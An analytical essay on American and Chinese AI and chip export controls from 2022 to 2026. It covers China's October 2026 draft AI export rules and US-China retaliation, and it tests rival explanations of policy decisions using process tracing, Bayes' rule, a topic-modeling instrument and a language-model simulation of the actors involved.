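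China sometimes restricts exports to American allies for reasons other than punishing them for joining the chip controls. When China's commerce ministry restricted sales to 20 Japanese organizations in February 2026, it gave as its reason that they had helped strengthen Japan's armed forces.

### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM and China's science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 license requirements among the AI items. The bans would cover, for example, tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical systems. The license requirements would cover some chip designs, AI agents, the core technology of large models, and techniques for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid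 US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely.

The provisions on large models resemble 4E091, the American control on weights that BIS abolished a month later.

| | American ECCN 4E091 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |
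| Covered technology | Weights | Weights, source code, architecture and some training methods |
| Published models | Exempt | Exempt once public |
| Use through an app or API | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Placing a model in a foreign data center | License exception for American and allied companies that met security terms | License, possibly automatic if the Chinese provider owns the data center |

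MOFCOM said it had referred to international practice, which probably explains the first threshold, on training operations. That threshold would have little effect in China now. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the limit. But four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for any one task. Counting training operations makes these models look weaker than they are. American chip controls have probably contributed to the shortage of computing power, and so indirectly to the need for a different test.

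The ranking test leaves officials much more discretion. A model could qualify by placing in the top ten for performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

Open models are the hardest part to interpret. The exemption clearly covers models that anyone can already download, but a developer about to publish a new one may need permission. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised automatic licensing for open-source development, which would let companies export once they had registered the exports. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publication. If so, Beijing would allow releases but expect developers to register them first. The uncertainty gives developers a reason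 to publish large models before the final version of the rules takes effect.

Chinese companies may have helped to keep this part mild. The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) reports that the ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about limiting foreign downloads of model weights. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad. The outcome is consistent with officials having listened to those warnings, but they may have wanted Chinese models to spread anyway.

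The rules for online access follow a similar commercial logic. A Chinese company could sell answers from a restricted model to customers in Brazil without a license, as long as the model stayed in China, but giving a Brazilian data center a copy of unpublished weights would count as an export. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the control would also not cover lightweight versions running on customers' own devices.

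Farrell now argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter) that the United States is no longer the only power with chokepoints. China's control of rare earths supports this, but its AI draft looks more like an attempt to keep know-how at home, which doesn't require a monopoly. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. The new registration duty applies when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, so officials would know about a similar sale in advance.

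### Does retaliation soften American rules?

If it does, we would expect American officials to drop provisions that China has made hard to keep, and to do so when China gives something up in return.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule seems tied to the trade truce between the United States and China. Under the November 2025 agreement described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended its October controls on rare earths and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. The agreement also covered tariffs, soybeans and fentanyl, so it is hard to say exactly what each concession was exchanged for. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later moved the rule's return from November 2026 to January 10, 2027. As Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension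 Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes, BIS gave no substantive reason, but the two governments had extended their truce to the same day.

BIS staff had reportedly thought the rule would be hard to implement, so the agency may have been glad to drop it as a concession. That would not explain why BIS kept the text and tied the rule's return to the truce.

The risk of Chinese retaliation did not stop American officials from releasing the rule on remote access on November 16, 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. China could easily retaliate by letting its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end as scheduled on November 27.

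The stakes for China were high. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule still took effect on November 19, and five days later China extended its pause on the minerals ban to January 10.

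American officials may have guessed that Beijing would wait. Hindustan Times quotes the Chinese scholar Zhao Minghao saying that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining the option to escalate. Or the pressure on the administration after the Nvidia scandal may have outweighed the risk. BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, which might have let officials argue that it was not a new restriction, though the Chinese government did not accept that.

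China had already announced its rare-earth controls when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, but in November 2026 China had only threatened to act. American officials may therefore respond more to retaliation that has begun than to warnings, although two cases are far too few to establish this.

Other countries' controls can also influence American ones. After China published its draft in October, the trade expert Wendy Cutler said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that it was only a matter of time before the United States responded with its own restrictions. The remote-access rule came a month later, but much of its text probably predated the Chinese draft, and BIS's announcement did not mention the draft.

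Successful threats are also hard to detect in published rules. An official who fears retaliation can leave a company off the Entity List or withhold a draft rule, and outsiders then have no decision to study. The delay in listing Megaspeed may be an example, if President Trump was right about the Commerce Department's reasons. The public learned of that delay only because of the scandal.

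## Which theory explains most when all are tested on the same decisions?

Most theories look convincing on the episode that suits them best. The advocacy coalition framework does well on October 2022, and theories of sudden change do well on November 2026. A fairer comparison tests every theory on the same decisions and separates evidence that favors one explanation from evidence we would see whichever was true.

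### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing is a method for testing causes within a single case. Researchers can't observe what the October 2022 controls would have been without Nvidia's lobbying, so they look for evidence that one cause would have left and another would not, such as the order of events, the wording of a draft or a record of who objected. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts this evidence by how much it strengthens or weakens an explanation.

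A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Failing the test rules out an explanation, or nearly rules it out, but passing adds little support because rival explanations may pass too. For example, a cause has to come before its effect, so China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 can't be the reason Biden adopted controls he had reportedly approved months earlier.

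A smoking-gun test relies on evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding such evidence strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly, since most motives leave no such trace. The closest example in the public record is the January 2026 requirement that whole shipments of H200s pass through the United States on their way to China, which is hard to explain without the tariff.

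Most evidence is weaker, the kind Collier calls a "straw in the wind". For example, BIS wrote that its October 2023 rules "reinforce" the 2022 controls on chips critical for military advantage. We would expect officials who cared about security to write this, but officials with other motives would probably have written it too.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. Bayes' rule avoids the problem by treating the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after we see evidence E:

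P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The Commerce Department may have opposed issuing the November 2026 rule. The evidence is BIS's announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale reads that announcement as a sign of a split between agencies.

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that before reading the announcement, we thought there was a 40 percent chance that Commerce had opposed the rule. If it had, we might put the chance of such an announcement at 20 percent, because agencies usually keep their disputes private. If it had not, we might put the chance at only 2 percent, because an agency rarely gives others the credit for its own rule. The result is:

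(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 0.080 / 0.092 = 0.87

The announcement would raise the probability from 40 to 87 percent. If BIS had made no such announcement, the probability would fall only to 35 percent under the same assumptions. This difference makes the announcement a smoking-gun test rather than a hoop test, in which the absence of the evidence would have the larger effect.

The answer depends heavily on the 2 percent chance of the announcement without any opposition from Commerce. The White House may simply have wanted Treasury Secretary Bessent to get the credit. If that possibility raised the chance to 10 percent, the final probability would be 57 percent.

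We also can't count Bessent's television interview and Trump's remark about "two different views" as independent evidence, because both concerned the listing of Megaspeed, and all three pieces of evidence may come from one quarrel between two cabinet secretaries. Even if Commerce did oppose the rule, we would need other evidence that its opposition delayed the rule or changed the text.

### Seven decisions and seven explanations

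The table applies seven explanations to seven decisions. The letters stand for adoption (A, why officials acted at all), timing (T), content (C, why they chose these provisions) and direction (D, why they tightened or loosened the controls). A capital letter means the explanation accounts for that aspect well. A lowercase letter means it does so only partly, or the evidence is thin. A dash means the explanation adds little, and a question mark means too little is public to judge.

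| Decision | Security | Market | Humanitarian | Coalitions | Bureaucratic politics | Gradual change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | A t c D | t c | – | a C | t | c | t |
| October 2023: revised limits, more countries | A c D | c | – | d | t c | a c | – |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Framework | A c D | c | c | d | ? | c | t |
| May 2025: Framework not enforced | c | A t D | – | d | c | c | a |
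| January 2026: H200 sales to China | c | A C D | – | d | c | c | – |
| June 2026: letter to Anthropic | a t d | – | – | – | c | C | t |
| November 2026: remote access | A c D | c | – | ? | t | c | a T |

Security explains the most, but mainly on the broadest questions of why a decision was adopted and why it tightened or loosened the controls. It accounts well for both in four decisions, all of which tightened the controls. Market motives also account well for both in the two decisions that loosened them. The market column has an advantage, though, because it combines three motives: national economic interest, corporate lobbying and government revenue.

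The explanations do much worse on details. None accounts well for the content of more than one decision, and four of the seven decisions have no good explanation for their content. Only one decision has a good explanation for its timing.

Counting letters would be misleading. Gradual change has one in every row because BIS almost always reuses old text, which is a fairly safe prediction about any regulator. Direction is also easy to explain, since a wish for security is compatible with almost any tightening.

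### The hardest marks

Coalitions explain the October 2022 controls better than security does, because agencies facing the same threat wanted different rules. The evidence for coalitions comes mostly from the controls on chipmaking machines, which follow CSET's proposals much more closely than the chip controls do.

The Framework shows why motives rarely score more than a small c. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes it as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. The paper, written a week before the compliance deadline, suggested that Trump's officials could keep balancing these aims through country tiers. They could also put one aim first, by restricting even allies to increase control, repealing the rule without a replacement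 to promote American products, or negotiating separate deals to gain leverage. The same three aims could therefore have produced at least four very different policies.

The humanitarian column has only one mark, for the Framework's single human-rights criterion. The humanitarian explanation would do much better if the table included the 2019 Xinjiang listings. The choice of decisions therefore affects which explanation seems strongest, and a table limited to major chip and model rules favors security and commerce.

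The market explanation for May 2025 has good support. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* reports that Commerce called the Framework "overly complex" and harmful to American innovation. Oracle and Nvidia had criticized it, and seven Republican senators had warned that it would drive customers to cheap Chinese substitutes. But officials were also reportedly considering lowering the limit on small orders exempt from licensing from about 1,700 H100s to 500. A wish to sell more chips does not easily explain that proposal.

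When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating the EAR, according to Mondaq. The warning could serve security by weakening Huawei, or it could serve Nvidia by discouraging purchases from a competitor. Because it fits both explanations, it does little to distinguish between them, and security gets only a small c.

The long neglect that followed is also weaker evidence for gradual change than it appears. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift when opponents can block a new text. But Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reports that by late July officials were debating whether to write a replacement. If so, it may have been late because they had not decided they wanted one, whether or not anyone could block it.

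The theory of gradual change best explains the June 2026 letter. A security motive can explain why officials wanted Anthropic's Fable model off the market, but not why they restricted foreign users in particular. Restricting users by nationality makes sense if officials were using an old export power for a new purpose.

For November 2026, sudden change gets the table's only capital T because the loophole was already known before the Nvidia scandal. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the House bill on remote access, telling Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud". Bureaucratic politics gets a small t because a dispute between agencies could explain why the rule had not come sooner.

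### Which explanations compete?

In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier agrees with the political scientist Sherry Zaks that rival explanations are only sometimes mutually exclusive. In November 2026, for example, security concerns could explain why officials wanted to restrict rented computing power, while gradual change could explain why they did it by reinterpreting and extending controls on chips. A quarrel between agencies could explain the delay, and the scandal could explain the release date. All four explanations could be true, so evidence for one need not count against the others. This is also why the worked example compared a hypothesis with its own negation rather than with another column of the table.

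Some explanations do conflict. The security and market explanations conflict over why officials loosened the controls in January 2026, unless security officials had gone back to wanting only a relative lead. The coalition and bureaucratic explanations conflict over October 2023, when Commerce may have wanted a looser limit because of Secretary Raimondo's beliefs or because of the department's mission.

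If a department's mission shapes its position more than its leaders' beliefs do, the position should stay the same when the leaders change. The Treasury's position on chip controls changed under new leadership between 2022 and 2026, which favors beliefs as the explanation. But the president had changed too, so this one case is only suggestive.

The two theories of sudden change could also be tested against each other, but the November 2026 rule fits both. Officials from outside Commerce wrote it, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, and they used older ideas, as Kingdon would expect.

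### Why the marks are uncertain

Testing seven explanations on four aspects of each of seven decisions requires 196 judgments, which is a lot to draw from seven events. The events are also not independent, because BIS repealed most of the January 2025 rule and reinterpreted the October 2023 rule in November 2026, and some of the same officials worked on several decisions.

Officials also deliberate in secret. Missing evidence should count against an explanation only if we would expect to see that evidence were the explanation true. Nobody has published a detailed account of how the agencies bargained over the Framework, but they may have bargained hard in private, so the table has a question mark there instead of a dash.

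Interviews fill some of these gaps, but the answers can be self-serving. Answers are more useful when they go against the speaker's interest, as when Alan Estevez, Biden's head of BIS, acknowledged continuity with Trump's first term. Even candid people can be wrong about why their colleagues acted.

A harder problem is that the usual test of a cause, imagining the case without it, fails when several causes were each sufficient. In May 2025, Trump's officials disliked Biden's Framework, chip companies opposed it, and the president was negotiating large chip sales in the Gulf. If each of these was enough on its own to end the Framework, removing any one of them would change nothing, and we would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

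Causes that lead to the same decision may imply different terms, so a decision's details can help identify its cause. Pressure from chip companies would more likely produce repeal without a replacement, while the Gulf negotiations would more likely produce separate agreements with each government. The confidential terms of the Gulf agreements would therefore be useful evidence.

### Can software measure what a rule is about?

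Two newer methods may reduce dependence on a few researchers' judgment. One uses software to compare the texts of many policies. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used 24 expert interviews to help collect 91 policies, including the Framework and several other chip and model controls. They sorted the policies into five areas: national security, industrial policy, antitrust, civil and human rights, and safety and security.

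Part of the researchers' method is topic modeling, in which a program converts passages into lists of numbers, uses these to group passages with similar meanings, and identifies each group by its typical words. They had it find ten topics in each area. In the Framework, two topics about controlled items and license exceptions each received 16 percent of the weight, while a topic about national security and foreign policy reasons received 13 percent. This result is plausible for a long regulation made up mostly of technical legal provisions.

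The researchers also scored each policy against written descriptions of 31 features, such as export controls or workforce training, using the passage that best matched each description. In 73 of the 91 cases, the policy scored highest in the area they had assigned it to. When they applied the method to 883 more documents, it assigned roughly the same share to most areas as two commercial language models did, but differed from them on the boundary between national security and safety.

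The individual scores are harder to trust. On export controls, the EAR's entry on integrated circuits scored about 44 out of 100, while a recommendation in Trump's 2025 AI plan for better enforcement of chip controls scored about 67. The regulation restricts exports and the recommendation only discusses doing so, so the method seems to give high scores for discussing controls. An EAR text on model weights, the Remote Access Security Act and a third measure have scores that are identical to two decimal places on all six national security features, which suggests an error.

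Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure which subjects a text covers, not its legal force. The method can't distinguish passages that restrict something from those that promote or exempt it. It could still help describe how BIS's stated reasons changed between 2022 and 2026, for example by showing when human rights language disappeared, but it can't show whether officials believed those reasons.

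### Thirteen simulated actors

The other method tries to recreate the politics. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 13 actors affected by the October 2022 controls, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers, TSMC, the European Union and Taiwan. Each actor had a profile of its goals, limits and past actions, drawn from public records. Two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, ran the simulation separately.

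In one version, the actors spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another, but they changed position in only 1 of 370 opportunities with DeepSeek and 13 of 390 with Qwen. American political actors favored expanding the controls, while companies on both sides of the rivalry wanted to adjust them. The simulated Chinese government favored keeping the controls because they supported its drive for self-reliance.

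In another version, the actors could propose joint projects, and none of the 77 coalitions they formed included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers required each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to their instructions.

These results are weak evidence of real motives. The profiles come from public records, which contain the same official justifications that process tracing is supposed to test. The researchers also told each actor its goals, so it is unsurprising that the actors rarely abandoned them. The simulated Chinese government supported the controls, which suggests a hypothesis but can't show whether the real government's protests are sincere.

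The simulation also models the American executive branch as a single actor, so it can't reproduce the 2022 dispute between the Treasury and the National Security Council or test whether bureaucratic politics affected the rule.

Knowledge of later events also seems to have leaked into the simulation. Both models learned from text that runs to about 2024. In one exchange, the simulated American government proposes extending the 2022 limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China in response to those limits. A model trained on accounts of these events can reproduce them without capturing what caused them.

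In the wider study, too, simulated actors that interacted predicted less accurately than a single model that considered all the actors together. Le and colleagues tested whether models could predict who would gain or lose from various AI policies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the single model scored 0.77, while separately simulated actors scored 0.65 without interacting and 0.70 after three rounds of messages.

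Predictions about undecided measures would be a better test, because the outcomes can't be in any model's training data. Le and colleagues have set aside 68 predictions about whether proposed measures will pass, to score after the current Congress adjourns on January 3, 2027. Even a perfect score would show only that the models can predict what legislators do, which is possible without explaining why they do it.
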